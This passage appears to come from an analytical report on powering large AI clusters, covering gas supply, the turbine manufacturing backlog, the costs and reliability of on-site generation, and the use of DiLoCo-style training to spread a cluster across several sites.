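The constant 0.51 sets the total at 20 bcf over 30 years. On this curve a well's output falls by a third in the first year and by half by the end of the second. Because output from the first wells would be falling while the rigs drilled the last ones, 40 rigs would need about 16 months and 1,900 wells to reach the 14.4 bcf a day that 100 GW requires. Holding production at that level would take 16 rigs at first and about seven in the long run. Many shale wells decline faster in their first year, which would raise the early numbers.

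The drilling still looks manageable. Aschenbrenner puts the Marcellus at about 40 rigs in 2024 and 80 in 2019. The existing 40 are needed to replace the decline in existing wells, but he proposes adding 40 more, which would return the region to its 2019 level for a little over a year.

### Pipelines and exports

Moving the gas is harder than producing it. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which can carry 2 bcf a day from West Virginia to Virginia, opened in 2024 after more than six years of construction and lawsuits. It could supply about 14 GW of combined-cycle plants, so a 100 GW cluster far from the wells would need about seven pipelines like it. Developers can avoid most of that pipeline construction by building near the gas, as Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 plan to do with a 5 GW project in West Texas, according to Dubach.

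Exporters compete for the same gas. The United States exported about 12 bcf a day as liquefied natural gas in 2024, as much as Aschenbrenner's 1,200 wells would produce, and companies were building terminals that could roughly double those exports by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner writes that US gas production more than doubled in a decade and that a second doubling could power nearly four clusters, but in his footnote he counts only shale gas, about 70 bcf a day in 2020. Total US production grew by a little more than half in the decade before he wrote, because output from older fields fell.

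Competition for gas would raise its price, but that would matter little to an AI company. At $4 per thousand cubic feet, a 1 GW combined-cycle plant burns about $210 million of gas a year. If the price doubled, the extra $210 million would be about 2% of the yearly cost of a $50 billion data centre that lasts five years. The increase would affect households, factories and other power plants much more.

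Fuel therefore remains the easy part of powering one 100 GW cluster near the wells. It would be harder to supply for all AI chips, the subject of Aschenbrenner's larger claim. If half of that 485 GW were in the United States, powering it with gas would take about 35 bcf a day, nearly as much as the Marcellus and Utica produced in 2024.

### How manufacturers build a heavy turbine

Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to obtain than gas, though he wrote that building enough of them "seems doable". A heavy gas turbine, the kind used in large combined-cycle plants, produces around 400 MW. Its compressor squeezes air into combustion chambers, where the gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins rows of blades on a shaft that drives the generator.

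The combustion gas that drives a gas turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal in its hottest blades. The blades survive because cooling air flows through fine channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the outside. To make these blades, a foundry pours a nickel alloy into a mould around a ceramic core, often cooling it so slowly that the whole blade forms a single crystal. Workers then dissolve the core to leave the channels, and coat the blade. A flaw at any stage means scrapping the part. Few foundries can do this work, and they also supply makers of jet engines.

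The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* describes a spring 2026 workshop of manufacturers and researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They named cobalt, yttrium, hafnium and rhenium among the materials the industry depends on for alloys and coatings, and they expected a long-term shortage of workers skilled in casting, coating and repair. Many turbines installed around 2000 also need major overhauls now, which takes capacity from the same suppliers. Edgar Lara-Curzio, who chaired the workshop, said the immediate need, until the United States has many more factories, is for ways to get more good parts out of the existing ones.

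### Orders, reservations and output

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the gas turbine market and sell places in their production schedules as well as turbines. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that customers often pay a deposit of 20–25% of the turbine contract to reserve a slot before they have hired a builder or settled their fuel supply. At the end of 2025 it had 40 GW of firm orders and 43 GW of reservations. It had priced the reservations 10 to 20 points higher than the orders.

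Turbine reservations are much better evidence of real demand than requests to connect to the grid. If turbines cost $1,000 per kW, the deposit on 1 GW is $200–250 million, compared with $100,000 to join the Texas grid-connection queue. Even so, some reserved turbines will never run or will go to a different buyer.

The growth in GE Vernova's contracts also gives a rough measure of its output. If no customer cancels, the turbines shipped in a quarter equal the contracts at the start of the quarter plus new agreements, minus the contracts at the end. The first row uses GE Vernova (2026), and the second uses Jaffe (2026), who covers all three manufacturers. The third combines the October results from GE Vernova (2026) with the new-agreement total from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*.

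| Quarter of 2026 | Newly signed | Under contract at the end | Implied shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 GW | 100 GW | 4 GW |
| Second | 20 GW | 116 GW | 4 GW (3 GW reported) |
| Third | 11 GW | 122 GW | 5 GW |

That is about 13 GW in nine months, or 17 GW a year. At that pace the 122 GW would take seven years to deliver. In July the company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Delivering all 122 GW by the end of 2031 would require about 23 GW a year. The company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026.

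Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of firm orders in March 2026 and was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year, according to S&P Global. It booked 15 GW more in the next quarter, but its backlog rose only to 69 GW, which implies it delivered about 6 GW. Including reservations, it expected 90–100 GW of commitments by the end of September. Mitsubishi had orders for 35 GW of large turbines, by Jaffe's count. Together the three manufacturers have promised roughly 250 GW.

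Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's factories can make 60–70 GW of gas turbines a year, while orders exceed 100 GW, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The investment bank Jefferies expects capacity to reach 87 GW a year in 2028 and 111 GW in 2030, still short of the 129 GW it expects customers to want. Capacity would grow about 12–17% a year from now to 2030. By comparison, Dean expects AI power in the United States to double during 2027, and the power of the cluster in Aschenbrenner's scenario more than triples each year.

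### Delivery times and prices

Wood Mackenzie found that buyers waited almost five years for a gas turbine in 2025, up from about two in 2021. One of its analysts now puts the average US wait at six years, according to cash.ch. If waits rose steadily between 2021 and 2025, a turbine ordered in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published, would arrive around 2028. His two-year estimate may still be right for construction, but a buyer without a reserved slot now won't get a turbine until after his 2030 date.

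In February 2026 Wood Mackenzie forecast that waits for turbines would start to fall by 2027 as new factories opened. That is hard to reconcile with Jefferies' numbers. A backlog shrinks only when manufacturers deliver more than customers order, so either orders would have to drop well below their 2025 level of about 100 GW or factories would have to expand faster than Jefferies expects.

His cost estimate is also out of date. Bobby Noble of EPRI wrote in March 2026 that average prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kW in six months, according to The Vanguard USA. Cash.ch reports a price of $2,000–2,500 per kW for a new turbine, from the consultancy Aurora Energy Research. Both figures probably cover most of a plant, since one pair of new 14.5 MW turbines would have cost about $1,200 per kW. At $2,000–3,000 per kW, 100 GW of plants would cost $200–300 billion, two to three times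 his estimate and as much as 30% of his trillion-dollar budget for the whole cluster. GE Vernova expects its average price per kW to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews.

Buying used turbines is a partial way around the wait for new ones. Well-maintained used turbines cost $1,500–1,700 per kW, according to a dealer quoted by cash.ch. An analyst at the energy research firm Enverus thinks the used market is too small to make up for much of the delay.

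Climate pledges, the self-imposed barrier that Aschenbrenner criticised most sharply, have weakened more than the turbine shortage has eased. Dubach notes, for example, that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. The wait for turbines still grew, because permits and pledges have little effect on how many blades a foundry can cast.

### Turbine output against the scenarios

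The next table shows how much of the world's turbine output each scenario would take if gas supplied all of its new power. It uses PJM's 78% reliability rating for gas plants, so 100 GW of firm power needs 128 GW of plants.

| Scenario | New AI load a year | Gas plants needed a year | World turbine output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's leading company, 2027 | 6 GW | 8 GW | 60–70 GW | 11–13% |
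| All US AI in Dean's forecast, 2027 | 26 GW | 33 GW | 60–70 GW | 48–56% |
| Aschenbrenner's cluster, 2028–2030 | 45 GW | 58 GW | 87–111 GW | 52–66% |
| The same cluster at the power real hardware needs | 10–13 GW | 13–17 GW | 87–111 GW | 12–19% |
| Aschenbrenner's AI worldwide, 2028–2030 | 194 GW | 249 GW | 87–111 GW | 2.2–2.9 times |
| The same chips at the power real hardware needs | 100–108 GW | 128–138 GW | 87–111 GW | 1.2–1.6 times |

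The table overstates the need for gas turbines if manufacturers' totals leave out steam turbines. In a combined-cycle plant, the steam side adds about half as much power as the gas turbine produces, so the gas turbine capacity needed would be a third lower than each figure for plants. Solar panels, batteries and spare output from existing plants could also supply some of the new load.

The United States gets only part of the world's turbines. US demand was the main source of Siemens Energy's record orders in spring 2026, according to tED magazine, but GE Vernova alone has customers in 25 countries. A third of world output would give the United States 20–23 GW a year, less than the 33 GW that Dean's forecast would need in 2027. Half would give it 30–35 GW, and meeting the forecast would leave almost nothing for replacing old plants or supplying anyone else.

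Dubach counts over 250 GW of planned US gas plants, as much as the three big turbine manufacturers have promised to customers worldwide. Many of those plants therefore can't get a heavy turbine from these manufacturers before the 2030s.

Timing is as serious a problem for Dean's forecast as quantity. Power companies ordered most of the heavy turbines due in 2027 before he published, and until a few years ago nearly all buyers were utilities. An AI company that wants one of those turbines has to buy the slot from its owner or contract for the plant's power, which leaves less for others. That could work for the leading company's 8 GW but is much less likely to work for 33 GW.

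Powering a 100 GW cluster with heavy turbines by 2030 would take about half of the turbines that the three manufacturers have already promised. Data centre operators make up only a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment buyers, although some utilities also buy turbines to serve data centres. If the cluster's power were based on what real hardware needs, it would take about 32–40 GW of plants in total, or 13–16% of the promised turbines, which one very rich buyer could conceivably get.

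### Paying manufacturers to expand

Later in 2025, Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that AI companies could pay for more turbine factories to ease the shortage. Generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying twice as much for it would be worthwhile if the power came sooner. The three manufacturers expected to earn about $100 billion from 100 GW of turbines over five years, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If buyers paid $200 billion instead, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment.

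The figures from 2026 mostly support their reasoning about cost. At $2,000–3,000 per kW, a 1 GW gas plant costs $2–3 billion, or 4–6% of a $50 billion data centre. Idle chips cost about $10 billion a year, so a company could pay double for the plant and still save about $7–8 billion if the extra money brought power a year sooner.

But turbine manufacturers aren't short of cash. GE Vernova held $16.8 billion at the end of September 2026. It had returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in nine months, more than Dwarkesh Patel and Dean's estimate of a year's investment by all three companies. In October its board raised the limit on share buybacks from $10 billion to $20 billion. Siemens Energy plans to buy back up to €9 billion of its own shares by the end of its 2030 financial year (Käckenhoff and Steitz, 2026, *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf*). These companies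 could afford to build more factories but return much of the cash to shareholders instead, presumably because they doubt that the factories would be profitable.

Turbine manufacturers' doubts come partly from experience. Around 2000, they expanded because electricity demand seemed about to soar. In 2002 alone, power companies in the United States installed more than 50 GW of gas plants, which is over two-thirds of what today's annual world turbine output would provide. Demand then collapsed, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean write that the excess capacity almost bankrupted manufacturers. A turbine factory lasts for decades, and at normal profit margins it makes sense only if demand lasts another 10 to 30 years. AI companies can't promise that, because their chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and their need for new plants might end as soon.

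In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive saw no justification for making more than 20 GW of turbines a year, according to Utility Dive. Turbine makers also profit from scarcity. dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* reports that the company's gas division earned €1.1 billion more in its 2026 financial year than the year before, and credits high prices as well as strong demand. Siemens Energy expects revenue to grow by 12–14% a year until 2030 while its profit margin rises to 20–22%, which implies that it doesn't expect a price war.

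Besides a higher price per turbine, buyers would need to offer long-term purchase guarantees or pay for factories directly, which would shift the risk of another bust to the AI companies. No AI company has much reason to do this alone, since its rivals could also buy the extra turbines. The manufacturers' suppliers would need similar guarantees, because a new assembly hall can't produce turbines without castings. Even with that money, new foundries need time to train workers and raise the share of usable parts. Orders in 2026 might therefore increase supply by Aschenbrenner's 2030 date, but they come too late for Dean's 2027 forecast.

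Higher prices have begun to attract other suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market, according to Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Customers are also buying smaller machines, which Noble says arrive in 18 to 36 months. By his figures, the average turbine ordered in 2025 was about 119 MW, down from 146 MW a year earlier.

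## Generating power on site

Some of these smaller machines go straight to data centres for behind-the-meter generation, which supplies power to the chips without using the public grid. A developer with its own plant can start work before the utility has studied the site or built any lines.

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year for each gigawatt it runs. Each month without power therefore costs a 1 GW site $0.8–1 billion in revenue, much more than a month of expensive electricity. The IEA reports that large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for grid power, and its highest estimate for on-site gas power in the United States is about $220. At a load factor of 70%, the site uses 6.1 TWh a year, so paying the higher rate would add about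 $980 million a year, or roughly one month's revenue.

Revenue overstates the loss because a company waiting for power also avoids some running costs. But SemiAnalysis has since raised its estimates. In August 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that large amounts of computing available at short notice rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn over $100 billion by selling the output of their models. The second figure comes from a simulation that only SemiAnalysis's clients can use. Even if it is several times too high, developers have a strong reason to pay for early power.

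### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Pandey and colleagues give these figures for gas-fired equipment at the end of 2025. They expect waits and prices to keep rising.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months, or under 12 if refurbished | $1,500–1,800 |
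| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | a few weeks to install once made | $3,000–4,000 |

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground that drives a generator. It reaches full power within ten minutes of a cold start, and a crew can install one in two to four weeks. Delivery takes much longer, because manufacturers compete with the makers of heavy turbines and aircraft engines for the same scarce blades. New suppliers include ProEnergy, which rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s, and Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has sold its first 1.2 GW of turbines to Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene. Boom aims to make 200 MW in 2027, 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029, but it was still testing the engine when Pandey and colleagues wrote.

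Small industrial turbines run cooler than aeroderivatives and are cheaper to maintain, but they burn more fuel and take about 20 minutes to start. xAI chose 16 MW gas turbines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. Solar Turbines produced only about 600 MW a year between 2020 and 2024. Caterpillar plans to make 2.5 times as much in 2030 as in 2024, which would be about 1.5 GW a year if 2024 was an average year.

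Gas engines work like car engines, though the largest are over 14 metres long. They need few special alloys and lose less power than turbines in hot weather. Many companies can make the smaller models, which closely resemble data centres' emergency diesel generators. The main drawback is the number of engines a large plant needs. A 2 GW plant built from 5 MW engines needs at least 400, and if each needs a service every 2,000 hours, staff must do about 34 services a week. Larger engines reduce that work but can take ten months to install. Caterpillar plans to double its engine output between 2024 and 2030, while Wärtsilä, which mainly makes ship engines, is expanding only slowly.

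A fuel cell makes electricity without burning its fuel. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, which produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Because fuel cells emit almost no other pollution, they get air permits more easily than turbines or engines. They use about as little gas per MWh as a combined-cycle plant, but cost around twice as much per kW as the other small machines, and their stacks of cells wear out after five or six years. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, says it will be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts.

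By then, 12 suppliers each had orders for more than 400 MW of on-site gas equipment for US data centres, or at least 4.8 GW in total. Pandey and colleagues find that developers usually choose whichever supplier can promise an early date, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities.

### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Solar panels need no fuel or air permit, but they produce nothing at night. At the average output of US solar plants, a steady 1 GW load needs 4–5 GW of panels, plus about 14 GWh of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night. Batteries typically store two to four hours of their rated output, so this would take at least 3.5 GW of them. The IEA expects US data centres to have 10–12 GW of on-site batteries in total by 2030, not counting those that cover brief interruptions. Three 1 GW sites powered this way would use most of that capacity and would still need gas plants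 for a cloudy week.

Solar power is therefore more useful for saving fuel at a gas-powered site than for replacing the generators. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, but they usually buy it from plants that feed the grid. Those plants take one to five years to build, according to Tom's Hardware.

A nuclear plant produces power day and night, and a data centre built next to an existing one can get power early if the local power lines allow it. But this adds no generating capacity to the country, so other plants must replace the power that the reactor used to send to other customers.

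Restarting a closed reactor adds supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* lists three that are due to reopen: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Crane, the Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft has contracted to buy. It puts federal grants for the three at $4.4 billion. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

New small reactors could add much more power, but later. Data centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from them grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, according to the IEA, which expects the first projects to start around 2030. TechRadar reports that Amazon wants 960 MW from 12 such reactors, which may not run until the mid-2030s. Nuclear power can therefore add little new supply in time for the AI 2027 scenario, and only restarted reactors are likely to help before Aschenbrenner's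 2030 date.

### How much spare capacity a 1 GW site needs

Generators break down and need maintenance, so a site without a grid connection must install more capacity than it uses. The calculation starts with a plant of *n* identical units, each working with probability *a*. If the site needs *k* of them at once, the chance that it falls short is:

chance of shortfall = sum, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of C(*n*, *i*) × *a*^*i* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*)

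C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* working units from *n*. Pandey and colleagues report that the US grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time over the past decade, so a plant that matches it can fall short for about six hours a year.

The table gives the smallest plant that meets this standard for a 1 GW site, using the IEA's two availability rates and its capital costs, which fall from $2,500 per kW for a 50 MW turbine to $1,450 per kW for a 300 MW one.

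| Turbine size | Turbines that must run | Installed at 95% availability | Cost | Installed at 85% availability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 20 | 26 (1.3 GW) | $3.3 billion | 32 (1.6 GW) | $4.0 billion |
| 100 MW | 10 | 14 (1.4 GW) | $2.8 billion | 18 (1.8 GW) | $3.6 billion |
| 200 MW | 5 | 8 (1.6 GW) | $2.6 billion | 11 (2.2 GW) | $3.6 billion |
| 300 MW | 4 | 7 (2.1 GW) | $3.0 billion | 9 (2.7 GW) | $3.9 billion |

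Large turbines need more spare capacity because each breakdown removes more power. They also cost less per kW, so total cost varies less with turbine size than capacity does. Very small units can need much less spare capacity, only about 12% in the same calculation for 4.5 MW engines at 95% availability. The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30–70% more capacity than the demand they serve.

One planned site comes close to that. In Shackelford County, Texas, the energy company VoltaGrid will install 2.3 GW of small engines for a data centre with 1.4 GW of IT power. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of this 64% difference to cooling and other loads on the hottest days, and only 10–17% to spare units.

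Spare capacity also raises the price of power. The IEA assumes that gas costs about $4 per million British thermal units (roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas), that turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity, and that the cost of capital is 7%. Fuel then costs $34 per MWh. If the owner recovers the cost of the plant over 20 years, power from the plants in the table costs $80–88 per MWh in total at 95% availability and $95–103 at 85%.

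The IEA gives a much higher figure of $180–220 for 85% availability. Power from the table's plants costs about as much if the owner can count on only one generation of AI chips and so has to recover the plant's cost in five years, roughly the chips' working life.

The availability calculation is valid only if units fail independently, but a break in a site's only gas pipeline stops every turbine at once, and a heat wave reduces the output of all of them. The IEA suggests turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or separate diesel generators.

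The power use of AI training also changes faster than a turbine can follow. In a case the IEA cites, part of a data centre went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. An aeroderivative turbine that is already running can change its output by only about half its capacity in a minute. Operators cover the gap with batteries or with heavy spinning machines that release stored energy when demand jumps.

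### Plants at Memphis, Abilene and elsewhere

The best-known on-site plants belong to xAI, now SpaceXAI. It started Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 with rented turbines, Tesla batteries and 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. Renting let xAI avoid manufacturers' waiting lists, but the company ran turbines without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need them. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines the following month.

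For Colossus 2, the company built its power plant about a kilometre away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues write that Mississippi, unlike Tennessee, could issue a permit in time. This location put the plant outside Tennessee regulators' authority, although people in Memphis still live near its exhaust.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the capacity of the Southaven plant at about 495 MW in February 2026 and more than 1.2 GW in July. The July figure is as much capacity as Solar Turbines used to make in two years, but less than the 1.7 GW that Colossus 2 would have needed in November with every machine at rated power. The site therefore needs the grid, its batteries or more turbines to run at its maximum.

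At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe installed ten turbines with a total capacity of 360 MW, about 30% of what the finished site needs. These turbines may have powered the last two buildings when those buildings started up during the Texas pause. The two buildings need about 300 MW, which would leave only one or two turbines spare.

Meta and the pipeline company Williams are building two 200 MW plants for Meta's data centres in New Albany, Ohio. One, Socrates South, combines 15 turbines of three models with 15 engines, totalling 306 MW. A standardised fleet would be easier to maintain, so Pandey and colleagues conclude that Williams bought whatever it could get soonest.

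In November 2026 TechRadar reported that Anthropic was also investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, but it did not give their capacity. At $1,500–2,000 per kW, that sum would buy 1.7–2.3 GW of small turbines. Allowing for 30–70% spare capacity, they could supply 1.0–1.8 GW of data centres. Outside forecasters expect the company to have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, so most of its computing would still rely on other supply.

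### Planned capacity and running capacity

Announced plans are many times larger than what developers are building.

| What the figure covers | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Gas plants planned for US data centres, August 2026 | about 180 GW |
| On-site capacity proposed at data centres, spring 2026 | 70 GW |
| On-site capacity under construction, spring 2026 | 5.6 GW |
| On-site gas capacity expected worldwide in 2030 | 15–27 GW |

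The 180 GW figure comes from press reports on the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026. Tom's Hardware presents it as data centres deploying their own power. TRT Haber describes it as planned gas plants linked to data centres, and Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* as plants to power data centres. The last two don't limit the figure to on-site plants, so it may include plants that would supply data centres through the grid.

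That broader reading fits the other evidence better. Dubach counts just over 250 GW of planned US gas plants in total, including those of ordinary utilities, and almost three-quarters of that capacity is unlikely to be beside data centres. If all 180 GW were on site, on-site proposals would also have had to grow from 70 GW to that level in a few months. The 180 GW is therefore best treated as an upper limit on planned on-site capacity.

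The 70 GW and 5.6 GW figures come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the agency's spring report, and they mean that only 8% of the proposed capacity was under construction. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, about a fifth of US on-site gas projects had started, but that count includes sites where workers had only begun to clear the land.

An announced project can be far from completion. The largest proposal was Fermi America's 17 GW site at Amarillo, Texas, for which the company raised $746 million by selling shares. In April 2026 it had no tenant, buildings or chief executive, according to Energy Central.

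Investment decisions are firmer evidence because they commit a company's money to a plant. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* reports that US data centres with their own plants have approved more spending on new gas turbines since the start of 2025 than any country except the United States as a whole. Still, the capacity in operation is small. Southaven and Abilene, the two best-documented plants, total under 1.6 GW.

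The IEA expects the 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants in 2030 to serve only 9–20 GW of data centres, because some of the units are spares. In the United States, on-site projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity. Even 20 GW would be less than the 26 GW that Dean forecasts the United States will add in 2027 alone.

### Equipment, gas, permits and noise

The IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster than waiting for the grid, citing turbine waits of five years or more. Pandey and colleagues give waits of one to three years for small machines. Both can be right, since the longest waits are for heavy turbines. But the factories that build small machines make perhaps a few gigawatts a year, so these machines can speed up individual sites more easily than the expansion of the whole industry. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, and the IEA could trace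 only about a tenth of that directly to data centres.

On-site plants also burn more gas. With 40% efficient turbines, a 1 GW site at full load uses about 0.2 billion cubic feet a day, over a third more than it would with a modern combined-cycle plant. A large pipeline can supply several such sites, but a site without spare pipeline capacity nearby must wait for a new connection.

Air permits can take a year or more even in Texas, where Pandey and colleagues consider approval fast. They report that permitting delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites Oracle is developing for Stargate. Developers can choose places with quicker regulators, as xAI did, or buy fuel cells, but suppliers can't yet make enough fuel cells to replace turbines and engines.

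Neighbours object to the noise as well as the exhaust. TechRadar compares the noise at some sites to an international airport and blames the low hum for unexplained illnesses, though it cites no medical evidence. These complaints may matter most for plants that residents were told would be temporary.

### A bridge to the grid or a replacement

In Memphis and Abilene, the developers planned to use their generators until the utility could supply the site and then keep them as backup. This arrangement suits training because runs on large clusters must already be able to recover from frequent failures, so the plant needs fewer spare units. The site can also do without diesel generators. Even if a company scrapped one of the 1 GW plants in the table when the grid connection arrived, it would lose $2.6–4.0 billion, or 5–8% of the cost of a $50 billion data centre.

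Some suppliers argue that data centres should never connect to the grid. VoltaGrid sells power under long contracts, and designs, runs and maintains the plant much as a utility would. Over 20 years, this power would cost $20–43 per MWh more than grid power at $60 per MWh, or about $120–260 million a year for a 1 GW site. An AI company could easily afford that. Reliability is a harder problem because a single plant has no others to back it up, and particularly for inference, where customers notice an outage at once. The IEA finds that most data centre operators still prefer a grid connection.

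Pandey and colleagues see more developers combining the two approaches. These developers start with small turbines and engines while they build a large combined-cycle plant on the same site, then keep the small machines as backup. This saves fuel, but the developer still has to wait in the queue for heavy turbines. A grid connection used only for backup would reduce the spare capacity needed on site, but the developer would have to wait for the utility to approve it.

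SpaceX's plans will test how far on-site generation can grow. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the company to rely heavily on on-site gas for the 6–8 GW of data centres it wants to add in 2027. If all of it ran on gas with 30–70% spare capacity, SpaceX would need 8–14 GW of generators in one year, about half of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to have by 2030.

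## One site or many: spreading training across places and countries

Generators, pipelines and grid connections each serve a particular place, so the size of each site matters as well as total demand. A 100 GW cluster at one site would draw more than the record peak of the Texas grid, and no existing power system could deliver that much to one point. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the strongest US transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances, so about 15 of them would have to meet there. Some lines in China, India and the EU carry over 10 GW, but the cluster would still need nearly ten of those.

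If the same cluster were spread over 100 sites, as Aschenbrenner suggests in a footnote, each site would need 1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that three AI sites in the world were that large in November 2026. With the cluster spread out, the difficulty would be the country's total supply of fuel, turbines and transformers.

Even a few gigawatts in one place are hard to find. In early 2025, Bye wrote in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that the United States was highly unlikely to have more than three 5 GW sites by 2030 and might have none. A government could go further with emergency powers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding the planned sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW each, and finds that the extra power would be only about 2% of generating capacity in Texas and 6% in Pennsylvania. But those percentages are of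 total capacity, including the plants each state needs on its hottest afternoon.

### Joining 10 GW with fibre

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, and each makes the same change to its copy. The result is mathematically the same as training in one place, but every site has to wait for the exchange to finish.

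The exchange takes time for two reasons. Light needs about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, and the link can send only so many bits a second:

time per exchange = distance × 5 microseconds per km + data sent ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI applies this to a hypothetical 10 GW cluster of data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The cluster would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

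The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Beyond about 1.1 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), a larger batch adds little to what the model learns at each step. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add about 5%, or a quarter of a second. With links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second and 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives:

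4,800 × 0.000005 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

Distance accounts for only 0.024 seconds of this. A ring of 100 sites at the same spacing would be about 21,000 km long, with a delay of about 0.1 seconds. The whole exchange would then take about 0.3 seconds, slightly over the limit, unless the links carried about 8 petabits a second.

A link of 6 petabits a second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. On land, though, a company can lay as many fibres as it wants in one trench. Epoch AI estimates that the link would cost $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches), less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. Actual spending may be much higher. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth over $10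 billion to connect its data centres. That would still be only 2% of the cost of 10 GW of data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt.

The power supply is the weaker part of Epoch AI's example. The gas plants have spare capacity because they run mainly at times of peak demand. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most, about 800 MW, and produces only 2% of its maximum output over a year. The grid needs such plants most on summer afternoons, so the data centres would have to cut their use then. PJM, which covers much of the same region, is already short of capacity for 2028. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. It concedes that these plants probably couldn't provide so much capacity.

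### Synchronising less often

Data parallelism suits a site that sometimes loses power badly, because the other sites have to stop and regroup when one drops out. A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the sites less dependent on each other. Each site trains alone for many steps, then reports how far its parameters have moved:

combined update = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

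The training software treats this average like a gradient and applies it to every copy. Sites that exchange data every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much as sites that exchange it every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method has worked with 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality.

A newer version also removes the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 pieces and exchange one at each step. A central program combines the updates from whichever sites are ready while the chips keep working. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, each site would send 3 trillion parameters every 4.8 seconds. That takes about 10 terabits (10¹³ bits) a second, 1/600 of the bandwidth that data parallelism needs.

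Google has tried this over real distances, though only with small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1% and data parallelism 64.4%.

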